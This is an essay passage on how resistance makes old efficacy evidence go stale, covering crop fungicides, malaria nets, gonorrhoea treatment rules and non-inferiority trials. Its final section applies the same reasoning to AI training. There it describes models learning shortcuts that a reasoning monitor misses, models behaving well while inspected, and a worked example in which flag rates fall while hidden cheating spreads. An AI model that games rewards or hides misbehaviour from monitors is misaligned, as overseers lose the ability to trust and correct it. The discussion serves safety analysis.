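| Bixafen + trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole | 2016–17 to 2019–20 | 76% | 76% |

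The two sets differ too much to be joined into one sixteen-season series. Most of the earlier trials used two sprays, while the later ones used three or four. Disease was also heavier in the later trials, where the median unsprayed plot had a severity of 72.5%, compared with 59% in the earlier ones. Only two of the eight later mixtures appear in the earlier analysis, and the eight do not include tebuconazole on its own.

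Picoxystrobin with cyproconazole averaged 80% control in the first set of trials and 56% in the second. The extra sprays in the second set should have improved control, so they can't explain the drop, though heavier disease might account for some of it. The mixture showed no significant decline within the later trials because it had already lost much of its effect.

Results for trifloxystrobin with prothioconazole are harder to interpret. The mixture showed no significant decline in either set of trials, yet its average control was 84% in the first and 72% in the second. The earlier trials covered it for only six seasons, and the confidence interval around its trend included a fall from 80% to about 69%. The lack of a significant decline therefore does not show that the mixture stayed effective.

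#### Was it selection?

Comparing sprayed plots with unsprayed ones removes most of the effect of weather, because a wet season makes disease worse in both. Some of the effect remains because fungicides work better when staff spray before the first symptoms appear, and an early epidemic can cause symptoms before spraying starts.

Poor application and counterfeits are unlikely to explain the decline, since trial teams sprayed known products at label rates. The mixture of trifloxystrobin and prothioconazole also barely lost efficacy, while other products in the same trials got much worse. If spraying had become sloppier across the network, or the weather had made fungicides in general less effective, this mixture should have declined too.

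The trials did not measure resistance, so Dalla Lana and colleagues rely on separate surveys, which found mutations in the gene for tebuconazole's target in fungus collected in 2010. Tebuconazole's performance dropped steeply after that year, which is consistent with resistance. The researchers describe the decline as "possibly linked" to resistance, but their abstract calls resistance the likely driving force. The abstract's wording is more accurate, because few other explanations remain.

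The evidence for resistance is stronger for benzovindiflupyr, the ingredient common to the two declining mixtures in the later trials. It is an SDHI, a class of fungicides that Brazilian farmers began using against rust after 2013. Barro and colleagues cite a study of a mutation that makes the fungus less sensitive to SDHIs. The mutation was not found in samples collected before SDHIs went on sale. Once it appeared, it was more common in plots sprayed with SDHIs than in unsprayed plots, and its frequency rose the following season. Selection would produce this pattern, but bad weather or poor spraying would not.

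### When unsprayed land carries resistance too

Spores travel, which weakens comparisons between sprayed and unsprayed land. *Spatial and Temporal Aspects of Fungicide Resistance in Venturia inaequalis* (Weber, Busch and Wesche, 2025) covers apple scab in the Lower Elbe region of northern Germany, where four classes of fungicide had lost efficacy after 3, 15, 2 and 9 years of widespread use. Its samples from 2021 and 2022 included fungus from abandoned orchards and untreated trees. In the centre of the region, more than half of the fungus from these places was resistant to two classes of fungicide at once, one of which growers had stopped using against scab in 1975.

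The abandoned orchards there were probably full of resistant fungus because decades of spraying had changed the fungal population of the whole district. A researcher who compared only sprayed and abandoned orchards might therefore conclude that spraying had little effect on resistance. Untreated land works as a comparison early on, before resistance has spread into it.

Outcomes in the same survey varied greatly between fungicides. Resistance to a third class, the anilinopyrimidines, had disappeared 15 years after it was widespread. Weber and colleagues found no resistance to SDHIs after more than five years of regular use. German growers had always sprayed SDHIs before infection and together with a second fungicide that attacks the fungus in several ways. In Brazil, benzovindiflupyr was used with fungicides from a class to which rust was already partly resistant, which may be why it lost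 efficacy so much sooner.

Some treatments stay effective far longer. McCallum and colleagues mention a potato disease that has not become resistant to the fungicide difenoconazole in more than 20 years of widespread use, which other researchers attribute to the fitness cost of resistance. Records of failure are easier to find than records of lasting efficacy, so a collection of famous cases will make decay look faster and more certain than it is.

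### Blackleg: a clear result indoors and a muddy one outdoors

In a glasshouse, researchers can keep stray spores out and choose the starting level of resistance. McCallum and colleagues did this with blackleg, the canola disease whose control failed once 1% to 10% of the fungus was resistant. They mixed resistant and susceptible spores in known proportions and used them to infect plants grown from seed that was either coated with the fungicide fluquinconazole or left uncoated. Then they collected the next generation of spores and measured resistance again.

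On plants treated with the fungicide, the share of resistant spores rose from 1% to 15.4% in one generation, multiplying the odds of resistance by 18 in a single season. On untreated plants, the share fell from 1% to about 0.5%, though that change was only marginally significant. When the starting share was 10%, treatment raised it to about 44%. The treated and untreated groups began with the same fungus and grew under the same conditions, so the fungicide must have caused the difference. This is the most direct demonstration of selection among the crop studies here.

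The experiment also showed how an early check can mislead. In the 2022 run with 1% resistance, the coating still protected the seedlings' first leaves well. But at maturity, the stems of treated plants were as diseased as those of untreated ones, and stem disease causes the yield loss.

The researchers then set out pots of canola in 20 South Australian fields, among old crop stubble that naturally releases the fungus. They compared disease in treated and untreated plants. Resistance ranged from 1.8% to 30% in the 19 fields where they could measure it. If the glasshouse result carried over directly, the fungicide should have been least effective where resistance was highest.

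Across the 19 fields, the correlation between resistance and disease in treated plants was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the field with 30% resistance, treated plants had about a quarter as much disease as untreated ones, while in another with only 2.4% resistance, they had almost two-thirds as much.

Resistance may matter less in the field than in the glasshouse. McCallum and colleagues suggest that disease pressure and the timing of infection could each shift the level of resistance at which control fails. This is plausible, but the field test was also weak. Each site had just three pots of four plants, so a few atypical plants could change its result. All 19 fields had more than 1% resistance, and 14 had between 1% and 5%, which left little contrast to detect. With so few fields, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6.

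The trial also included pots of seed coated with fluquinconazole and two other fungicides, and these plants had no disease at 16 of the 20 sites. So the disease was controllable even where fluquinconazole alone did badly. But three fungicides might control even a fully susceptible fungus better than one, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of resistance.

A resistance test can show a farmer that a fungicide may fail, but not how well it will work in a particular field in a given year.

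### Bed nets and resistant mosquitoes

Bed nets treated with pyrethroids, a family of insecticides, are among the main defences against malaria in Africa. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) reviewed trials that ran between 1987 and 2001, and found that treated nets reduced child deaths by 17% compared with no nets. Pyrethroid resistance has since spread through much of the continent's mosquito population, so the mosquitoes in those trials are no longer typical.

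Researchers can't repeat those trials, because it would be unethical to leave one group of children without nets. Kleinschmidt, Bradley and colleagues therefore followed about 40,000 children in five countries (*Implications of insecticide resistance for malaria vector control with long-lasting insecticidal nets*, 2018). Children who slept under nets had 38% fewer malaria episodes than those who did not, and malaria was no more common in areas with more resistance. This suggests nets still help. But families who use nets may differ from other families in ways that also affect malaria, and areas with more resistance may differ in their climate or health care.

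*Effectiveness of a long-lasting piperonyl butoxide-treated insecticidal net and indoor residual spray interventions* (Protopopoff, Mosha and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in Tanzania that avoided this problem by weakening the resistance itself. Some villages received ordinary pyrethroid nets, and others received nets that also contained piperonyl butoxide, a chemical that blocks the enzymes many resistant mosquitoes use to break pyrethroids down. After 21 months, 62% of children in the villages with ordinary nets were infected, compared with 45% in the villages with piperonyl butoxide nets.

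Piperonyl butoxide kills few mosquitoes by itself, so it should add little where mosquitoes are susceptible to the insecticide. Most of the difference between the groups is therefore protection that the ordinary nets had lost to resistance. Random assignment makes weather, housing and poor net use unlikely explanations, since these should have affected both groups about equally. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how much resistance harms people, rather than how common it is.

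The benefit of piperonyl butoxide may not last as long as the net. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness against malaria of three types of dual-active-ingredient long-lasting insecticidal nets* (Mosha, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of net elsewhere in Tanzania. After two years, nets with piperonyl butoxide were no longer clearly better than ordinary ones. Nets that combined a pyrethroid with chlorfenapyr, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes in a different way, were still better, with 26% of children infected, compared with 46% in the group with ordinary nets. Nets tear and their chemicals wear off, so a net's failure in its third year is not by itself evidence of resistance.

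The old trials were probably right that nets save lives, and a net blocks some bites even if its insecticide does nothing. But the 17% figure may well be too high where resistance is common, and no trial can measure by how much without a group of children who have no nets.

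## How medicine and farming keep efficacy evidence current

Health agencies and pesticide regulators track the target organisms to learn how far old efficacy trials still apply, and they try to slow the selection for resistance that puts those trials out of date. They rely on tracking because nobody can rerun the bed-net trials of the 1990s, and researchers seldom repeat the first trials of a drug or fungicide once it is in wide use.

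### Rules for withdrawing a drug

Doctors usually treat gonorrhoea without knowing which drugs will kill it, because the standard test detects the bacteria's genetic material but not their drug resistance. Most patients therefore get whatever the national guidelines recommend. The guidelines depend on sentinel surveillance, in which selected clinics regularly send samples to a laboratory that measures the lowest concentration of each drug that stops the bacteria growing (the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC). The WHO recommends changing the first-line drug when at least 5% of cases fail treatment or are resistant, according to *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*.

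The American programme tested 5,061 isolates in 2017, an average of 196 per site (*Evaluating spatially adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea*). That is enough for a national estimate, which would have a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way if 5% of infections were resistant. But at the same rate, a single site testing 200 isolates could easily find from 4 to 16 resistant ones (2% to 8%), so one year of local data can't show whether a city has crossed the threshold.

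Delay is a bigger problem than sampling error. If 5% of infections are resistant to ciprofloxacin, the share a year later is 8.6% at the rate resistance grew in France and almost 14% at the rate it grew in Shanghai. Whittles and colleagues report that resistance in the UK had passed 5% among women, heterosexual men and men who have sex with men by 2002. The guidelines kept ciprofloxacin until 2005.

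The WHO judges malaria drugs by treatment failure rather than laboratory resistance. It advises countries to test their recommended drugs on patients at sentinel sites at least every two years, and to change a drug once treatment fails in 10% or more of patients. Researchers compare the parasites' genes before and after treatment so that they don't count new infections as failures. Treatment failure matters directly to patients, but it becomes common only after resistance has spread. A study in Anlong Veng, Cambodia, found that the failure rate of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine had reached about five times the WHO threshold. Cambodia fully abandoned the combination two years after the study was published.

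China kept ciprofloxacin for much longer, although resistance was already well above 5% around the time the drug entered the national gonorrhoea guidelines. Gu and colleagues cite a 2001 WHO document for the 5% rule. In 2001 nearly all gonorrhoea in China was already resistant to ciprofloxacin, but the guidelines kept the drug for another six years. The guidelines had also kept penicillin until 2000, raising the recommended dose as the drug became less effective, although most of the world had dropped it in 1985.

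Ceftriaxone, China's next first-line drug, shows why the rule is hard to apply mechanically. In Shanghai, at least 5% of samples had been non-susceptible to it every year since 1998, but Gu and colleagues concluded that it still worked and recommended doubling the dose to 500 mg. This is defensible, because a sample just over the breakpoint does not always mean a failed treatment, and the alternatives were poor. Spectinomycin still killed almost every sample, but it works badly against throat infections.

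Many countries lack the data to apply the rule. In 2020, only 36% of countries reported gonorrhoea resistance to the WHO's surveillance programme, according to WHO's *Multi-drug resistant gonorrhoea* (2025). Bala and Sood (2010) explain in *Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* that the bacteria are difficult to grow and need special media and trained staff. Genetic tests have worsened the data shortage, because a clinic that diagnoses gonorrhoea without growing the bacteria has no culture to send for MIC testing.

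A single study can influence which drug a country uses. *Antimicrobial susceptibility profile of Gonococcal isolates* reports that Ethiopia replaced ciprofloxacin with ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea after researchers tested samples from men in Addis Ababa in 2014. Ceftriaxone may also become less effective in some places. Wi gives ceftriaxone resistance rates of 20% in Viet Nam and 15% in Cambodia for 2023, but warns that these come from sentinel clinics and are not national estimates.

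#### Is 5% the right threshold?

Yaesoubi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea*, point out that there is little evidence for the 5% resistance threshold for replacing a drug. A higher threshold keeps an old drug in use for longer, which delays resistance to its replacement. But more patients then receive a drug that doesn't work, and they can infect others before a second treatment cures them.

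The researchers simulated 50 years of gonorrhoea among men who have sex with men in the United States, with two hypothetical first-line drugs and a last-resort drug. They measured the useful life of the first two drugs by adding up, year by year, the share of successful treatments that used either one. Near the 5% threshold, each additional year of useful life came with about 15 extra cases a year per 100,000 men.

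Better use of the same 5,000 tests a year could avoid that trade-off. Reviewing the results every quarter instead of every year added 0.82 years of useful life without causing more infections. Annual reviews did about as well if health officials switched drugs when resistance passed 10.1% or rose by more than 1.6 percentage points in a year. These gains are small, amounting to about 80 more successful treatments a year with the first two drugs in a group of 100,000 men with roughly 5,200 cases.

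Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence*, found that thresholds from 1% to 10% all led to similar numbers of infections, costs and health losses. A threshold of 1% to 2% did best if a new antibiotic arrived in year 30 and laboratories tested infections that the first treatment had failed to cure. This makes sense because preserving an old drug matters less when a replacement is coming. Both models cover one population and use hypothetical drugs, but they suggest that choosing between 3% and 7% matters much less than acting before resistance reaches 80%.

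### Why breakpoints have to change

The committees that set breakpoints look at the MICs of microbes that have never acquired resistance, how much drug reaches the infection at the usual dose, and, where they can, how often patients recover at each MIC. The highest MIC found in microbes without acquired resistance is called the epidemiological cut-off. A microbe with a higher MIC has probably acquired resistance, though the drug may still cure the patient.

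The two kinds of limit therefore serve different purposes. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reports that 19.1% of European gonorrhoea samples in 2024 were above the epidemiological cut-off for azithromycin. That is evidence of widespread change in the bacteria, but it does not mean that azithromycin would fail in 19.1% of patients.

A breakpoint also helps doctors judge which patients an old trial's results still apply to. Suppose a drug cured 98% of patients in a trial where no infection had an MIC above 0.06 mg per litre, and the breakpoint was 1. An infection with an MIC of 0.5 would count as susceptible, even though the trial included none like it. If doctors later find that such infections often survive treatment, the committee can lower the breakpoint to 0.125. The trial result would stay the same, but doctors would no longer apply it to infections with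 an MIC above the new breakpoint.

Bala and Sood note that a single 500 mg dose of ciprofloxacin once cured essentially every patient with gonorrhoea. That figure now greatly overstates the chance of cure for a patient whose infection hasn't been tested, but it is still a reasonable guide for one whose bacteria are susceptible. A test that identified susceptible infections during the first visit would let doctors use ciprofloxacin again for those patients and reserve ceftriaxone for the rest.

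*Economic value of gonorrhea resistance testing in the United States* (2026) estimates what a resistance test would be worth. If half of infections resisted ciprofloxacin and 5% resisted ceftriaxone, a ciprofloxacin test costing up to $7 would pay for itself in direct medical costs. Among men who have sex with men, a test for a single drug would be worth $31 to $114, including the benefits of slower resistance and less need for new antibiotics. Most of the value therefore goes to future patients, so a clinic that pays only for current patients has little reason to buy the test.

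Laboratories can apply a new breakpoint to old samples only if they kept the minimum inhibitory concentrations (MICs). British surveillance records included them, so Whittles and colleagues could recalculate ciprofloxacin resistance for 2000. From 1998 to 2003, the Shanghai laboratory tested tetracycline only at 16 mg per litre, so nobody can now tell how many of those samples were resistant at the usual breakpoint of 2 mg per litre.

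Even a good breakpoint applies only to a particular dose and part of the body. According to the WHO, all but one of the confirmed failures of ceftriaxone-based treatment were in the throat, where antibiotics penetrate poorly. A low MIC is therefore less reassuring for a throat infection than for a genital one.

### Testing a new drug against an old one that has weakened

Giving a placebo to patients with a serious infection is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new antibiotic with an existing one. If the existing drug cures nearly everyone, they have little chance of showing that the new one is better. They often run a non-inferiority trial instead, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set margin.

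American regulators describe two limits on the margin. The first, M1, is based on the old drug's benefit over placebo in earlier trials, and researchers typically aim to preserve at least half of that benefit. The second, M2, is the largest loss of efficacy that doctors would accept in exchange for another advantage, such as fewer side effects. Researchers should use the smaller limit.

Suppose 60% of patients recover from an infection without treatment, and an old trial found that a drug raised this to 90%, a benefit of 30 percentage points. Preserving half of that benefit would allow a new drug to be up to 15 points worse than the old one, but doctors will accept a loss of only 10, so the margin is 10. A new drug that passes should cure at least 80% of patients, 20 points better than no treatment.

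That reasoning requires the old drug to have the same benefit now as in its original trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Resistance can break it. If the old drug does nothing against resistant infections, the same 10-point margin permits much weaker drugs:

| Resistant share | Old drug's cure rate | Lowest cure rate within the margin | Benefit over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
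| 0% | 90% | 80% | 20 points |
| 20% | 84% | 74% | 14 points |
| 40% | 78% | 68% | 8 points |
| 60% | 72% | 62% | 2 points |
| 80% | 66% | 56% | −4 points |

Now suppose that 60% of infections resist the old drug and that a new drug cures 70% of all patients. The new drug passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in cure rates rules out its being more than 10 points worse than the old one. With 600 patients in each group, it would pass about 86% of the time. Anyone relying on the old trial would then conclude that the new drug was at least 20 points better than no treatment, when it is actually 10 points better. If the old drug still worked at full strength, the new drug would almost never pass. Once more than two-thirds of infections are resistant, even a placebo could pass in a large enough trial.

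Resistance tests can expose the problem. If the researchers compared the two drugs only in patients whose infections were susceptible to the old one, they would see cure rates of 90% for the old drug and 70% for the new one, and the new drug would fail the comparison.

Treatment effects also tend to shrink for reasons unrelated to resistance. In *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, Duro, Julious and Ren (2022) examined 2,489 placebo-controlled trials from 236 reviews across medicine, few of them about infections. They estimated that the latest trial of a treatment shows an effect about 12% smaller than the earlier trials combined. Patients on placebo may be doing better than they used to, and early trials with impressive results are more likely to be published and followed up. A 12% loss would reduce the 30-point benefit in the example to about 26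 points, a far smaller change than heavy resistance would cause.

#### Biocreep

Biocreep can occur when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one. If each new drug had a cure rate 3 percentage points lower than the last, the rate would fall from 90% to 75% in five generations, even though every drug had passed its trial.

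Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for biocreep in trials registered between 2000 and 2007. They obtained final results for 63 of the 83 trials that qualified. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones, so they concluded that biocreep was not imminent, at least on average.

Gladstone and Vach's later results were less reassuring. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), they simulated 174 real trials, about a quarter of them in infectious disease. In a typical trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the one it was tested against. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that 69% of treatments entering trials are worse. If half were worse, which fits the 2011 finding better, the average chance of a passing treatment being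 worse was 36%. "Worse" here includes differences too small for any patient to notice.

Neither study settles the question for antibiotics, because both compare new treatments with old ones without measuring whether the old ones had weakened. Resistance can lower the standard of treatment even if every new drug is as good as its predecessor at the time of the trial.

#### Trials of last-resort antibiotics

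The WHO puts some antibiotics in a Reserve group, meant for infections that other drugs can't cure. *Reserve antibiotics* (Moja, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 late-stage trials of seven such drugs. Fourteen were non-inferiority trials, with margins of 10 to 15 percentage points. Only four required patients to have infections resistant to carbapenems, powerful antibiotics such as meropenem. Most of the evidence therefore comes from patients whom an older drug would probably have cured.

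A weak comparator can also make a new drug look good. One trial compared ceftolozane-tazobactam with levofloxacin for urinary infections, and 26.5% of the bacteria in it were resistant to levofloxacin, compared with 2.7% to the new drug. Moja and colleagues call the new drug's better record at clearing bacteria a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that doctors would not have chosen levofloxacin where resistance to it was so common.

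Much of this is because the right patients are hard to recruit. Resistance test results usually take more than two days. By then patients have often started another antibiotic, and regulators prefer trial patients who haven't. Researchers in one later trial screened over 9,000 people to find 120 with carbapenem-resistant infections. More of these patients died on the new drug, cefiderocol, than on standard treatment, though the difference could have been due to chance.

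Moja and colleagues want publicly funded trials after approval, run through permanent networks that compare several drugs at once. They don't propose stricter approval rules, which might drive away the few companies still developing antibiotics. For the seven drugs they reviewed, they found only five comparative studies after approval. None assigned patients at random, and together they covered only two of the drugs.

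### Making a treatment last longer

Better surveillance shows how fast the evidence is decaying but doesn't slow the decay. To slow it, doctors and farmers have to change how they use the treatment, and most ways of doing so have immediate drawbacks.

A mixture works best when resistance to each ingredient is rare and independent. If one organism in 100 million resists drug A and one in 100 million resists drug B, only about one in 10 quadrillion resists both. The advantage shrinks if the organism already resists one ingredient, as soybean rust partly did in Brazil, because the other ingredient then has to control it mostly alone. A mixture also exposes the organisms to two treatments when one might have been enough.

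Rotation uses treatments in turn. In the log-odds model, each year of treatment A adds s to the log-odds of resistance to A. If resistance doesn't reduce fitness, a year of treatment B leaves those log-odds unchanged, so alternating A and B each year makes A last twice as many calendar years but doesn't add any years of use. If resistance does reduce fitness, the log-odds fall during the years of treatment B, and A can be used for more years in total. Rotating two products that attack the organism in the same way achieves very little.

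Farmers can also create refuges deliberately. American farmers who grow maize that makes its own insecticide have had to plant some ordinary maize as well. This works best when an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive. If one gene copy in a thousand is resistant, only about one insect in a million has two. The few that survive on the insecticidal maize mostly mate with the many susceptible insects from the refuge. The offspring of these pairs inherit only one copy, so they die on the insecticidal maize. If one copy is enough for survival, the refuge helps much less.

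Holding a drug in reserve reduces selection for resistance by limiting how many patients receive it. But it also limits sales, which discourages companies from developing such drugs, and it leaves researchers with fewer patients to study.

#### Fewer sprays

The simplest method is to use less of the treatment. Taylor and Cunniffe ran their wheat model 10,000 times with different levels of disease to compare one, two and three fungicide sprays a year against the leaf disease Septoria.

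In the first year, three sprays gave the highest yield, though one spray already controlled the disease well. By year 5, two sprays a year outyielded three, and by year 7 one outyielded two. The total number of sprays largely determined how resistant the fungus became, so six years of one spray and three years of two produced similar populations. In years of severe disease, the third spray eventually lost farmers more yield than it had gained them at the start.

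In the model, growing a wheat variety that resists the disease also protected the fungicide's efficacy. The variety initially cut the infection rates of sensitive and resistant strains by the same proportion, about a fifth. This narrowed the gap between the strains, which drives selection for resistance. In year 7, with two sprays a year, the variety raised yields by up to 1.39 tonnes per hectare when disease was severe. The fungus gradually adapts to the variety too, so breeders would have to keep replacing it.

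The exact years are uncertain. The researchers had no field trials comparing one, two and three sprays over many years. Their predictions of fungicide control were typically off by about 10 percentage points in the years used for fitting and 19 in later years. They also left out fitness costs. Including them would probably favour fewer sprays even more, since resistant strains would become less common whenever the fungicide was absent.

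Even if the model is right, an individual farmer may have good reason to spray three times. A tenant with a three-year lease gets the early gains and leaves the resistance to the next tenant. An owner who sprays less accepts more disease now and can still get resistant fungus from the neighbours' fields. Doctors face a similar conflict, because their patient benefits from the strongest drug while resistance mostly harms other people. Voluntary restraint is therefore unlikely to be enough where organisms spread easily.

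#### What pesticide regulators ask for

European regulators require companies to address resistance before they can sell a pesticide. An application must cover any known or likely resistance in the target pest. If the risk is significant, the company must also supply baseline sensitivity data and a plan for managing resistance. The baseline records how much the pest's sensitivity varies before farmers start using the product. Without it, a researcher who finds tolerant pests five years later can't tell whether the tolerance has spread or was always common.

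Soybean rust samples collected in Brazil before SDHI fungicides went on sale made the evidence linking resistance to spraying much stronger. Companies can collect such baseline samples only before a product goes on sale. Even these samples may include resistance that older, related products have already selected for.

A management plan may limit the number of sprays per season, require a second ingredient or commit the company to regular monitoring. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency also encourages companies to print a code on the label showing how the product attacks the pest, so that farmers don't rotate between two brands that work the same way. These measures make resistance part of the approval decision, whereas most of the antibiotic trials that Moja and colleagues reviewed did not require patients to have resistant infections. But a spray limit applies to one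 product on one crop, and a fungus may be exposed to several related products in neighbouring fields during the same season.

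## The case that AI training spoils safety evidence in the same way

In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) calls his first law the pesticide paradox: every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and a set of tests finds 90 of them. Once programmers have fixed those 90, the program is much better, but the same tests can't find the ten bugs that remain.

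Software bugs don't reproduce, so this is only filtering. Beizer's corollary, that test suites wear out, depends on a second mechanism. Programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits, so their new code contains fewer of the bugs that the tests can find. The better the feedback, the faster the tests wear out. The software does improve, so Beizer doesn't conclude that testing is futile. But a company that keeps no record of which bugs it finds can't tell how worn its tests are, and it may confidently ship a release that fails worse than any before it.

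A programmer usually wants the code to work, so they may well avoid mistakes that no test would catch. A training algorithm has no such aim, so it reinforces any misbehaviour that scores well because the monitor misses it.

### Rewarding what the monitor misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in 2022 in a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. MIRI's revised version of the list, *AGI Ruin*, states that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

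Giving up the misbehaviour avoids the detector's penalty, but so does misbehaving undetected, which pays better if the misbehaviour earns more than honest work.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to human graders. People make systematic errors when they rate answers, so training on their ratings rewards answers that exploit those errors. He also expects a sufficiently capable AI to mislead its overseers deliberately. The argument about detectors doesn't depend on that assumption, because training can favour misbehaviour that detectors miss even if the model isn't trying to hide it.

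In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turns the argument into a rule that developers should train on a model's output but never on what they find when they inspect how the model produced it. His reason is that inspection, such as reading the chain of thought, is how they learn that a good-looking output came from cheating. He was responding to an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept cheating without writing down its intentions.

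Mowshowitz expects a little training pressure to produce real improvement, with concealment appearing only as the pressure increases, because a model can learn to give up a shortcut more easily than it can learn to fool the monitor. If he is right, a short trial of the method would make it look safer than it is, much as a drug trial can miss resistance while it is still rare.

He also thinks developers can break the rule by accident. Suppose a monitor catches a model exploiting a hole in a coding exercise. The developers don't penalise the model, but they close the hole before the next round of training. The holes that stay open are the ones the monitor can't detect the model using, so training continues to reward the model for exploiting them. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility, although they had found no evidence of it at the time.

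People who share the worry disagree about how far it extends. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which is more favorable to training against detectors, reports that the researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on a judge's view of the output, because this also rewards bad outputs that look good. Wentworth's position would rule out the human-feedback training behind today's chatbots, while Mowshowitz's rule permits it.

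### What varies and what is inherited

Selection needs a population with variation, inheritance and unequal success, and an AI model is not obviously such a population. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that selection acts on "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that earns reward, because the training algorithm then strengthens the computations responsible.

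On this view, AI training meets Lewontin's conditions even though nothing dies or reproduces. A model's attempts at a task vary, since it works honestly in some and cheats in others. The grader scores some attempts higher than others, which provides the unequal success. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that successful behaviour carries over into later attempts, which serves as inheritance.

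Mallen and Shlegeris describe a second round of selection, in which developers inspect a finished model and either release it or change the training and try again. This can remove models whose faults show up in the inspection. But a model that is trying to get released has a reason to behave well while developers are looking, so repeated inspection may favour it over one whose faults are easier to see.

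They also accept that the scheme's predictions may be poor. A model caught taking one kind of shortcut early in training might stop trying that kind altogether, and so never discover a subtler version that gets rewarded. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the scheme leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

### The same equation

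The comparison with resistance is exact in one simplified case. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed behaviours. Behaviour i appears in a share w_i of attempts and earns an average reward r_i. Each behaviour has an internal score η_i, and the shares depend on the scores through a formula called softmax:

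w_i = e^(η_i) / (sum of e^(η_j) over all behaviours)

A policy gradient method changes the scores in the direction that raises average reward. A natural policy gradient measures the size of each step by how much the behaviour changes, not by how much the scores change. If R is the average reward over all attempts, the shares then change at this rate:

dw_i/dt = w_i(r_i − R)

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types that do better than average become more common. For any two behaviours it gives:

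ln(w₁/w₂) = ln(w₁(0)/w₂(0)) + (r₁ − r₂)t

The log-odds rise in a straight line, as they do for resistant versus susceptible organisms, but the difference in reward replaces the growth advantage s.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes a step-by-step version that makes examples easy to calculate. Each round multiplies every behaviour's weight by e^(reward × step size), using that behaviour's reward, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

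Suppose a hypothetical coding model does honest work in 79% of attempts, takes shortcuts visible to a monitor in 20%, and takes hidden shortcuts in 1%. Honest work succeeds half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. Every shortcut passes the automatic checks and would earn 1, but the developers subtract 1 whenever the monitor flags an attempt, so visible shortcuts earn 0 while hidden ones still earn 1.

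| Time | Honest work | Open shortcuts | Hidden shortcuts | All shortcuts | Share of shortcuts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 21% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 79% | 1% | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 9 | 47% | 0.1% | 53% | 53% | 0.2% |

By time 6, the monitor shows a 95% fall in shortcuts, but the model takes as many as it did at the start. If the developers had tested the monitor before training, they would have found that it caught 95% of shortcuts. That efficacy evidence would have been sound at the time, but training has since changed the mixture of behaviours it was based on.

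The penalty still does some good. Without it, shortcuts would make up 84% of attempts by time 6. Stopping at time 3 would have halved them, which fits Mowshowitz's expectation that real improvement comes first. But the flag rate keeps falling after the real rate has started to rise, so the developers can't use it to decide when to stop.

If the model had started with 80% honest work, 20% open shortcuts and no hidden ones, the penalty would have worked. At time 6, honest work would make up 99% of attempts and open shortcuts 1.2%. The monitor would flag about 1% of attempts whether or not hidden shortcuts were there at the start, so the developers could not use the flag rate to tell which situation they were in.

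If hidden shortcuts were a hundred times rarer at the start, they would catch up with honest work only 9.2 units of time later. As with resistant organisms, though, the equation is unreliable at the very beginning, because a behaviour that appears in one attempt in 10,000 may never occur during a short training run, in which case training can't reward it.

#### When rare behaviours rise slowly

The plain softmax gradient, a simpler method than the natural one, gives a much less alarming result. It changes each behaviour's score at this rate:

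dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − R)

The extra factor w_i makes the score of a rare behaviour change slowly, because the model seldom tries the behaviour and so seldom earns reward for it. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails after that. A player trained with the plain gradient is slow to switch, because by then it almost never plays tails.

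In the coding example, the score for hidden shortcuts initially rises by about 0.006 per unit of time, and the score for honest work by 0.075. Hidden shortcuts therefore fall further behind honest work at first, even though they earn twice as much. At time 6, the shares are 88% honest work, 11% open shortcuts and 0.8% hidden shortcuts. With the same step size, hidden shortcuts catch up with honest work only at about time 590, compared with 8.7 under the natural gradient.

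Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the plain gradient, every behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks towards zero if training goes on long enough. The two methods therefore eventually give the same result, but a developer who stops at time 50 would see hidden shortcuts spread under one and not the other.

Neither equation describes a real language model exactly. The same parameters control many behaviours at once, and training can create new behaviours as well as change the shares of old ones.

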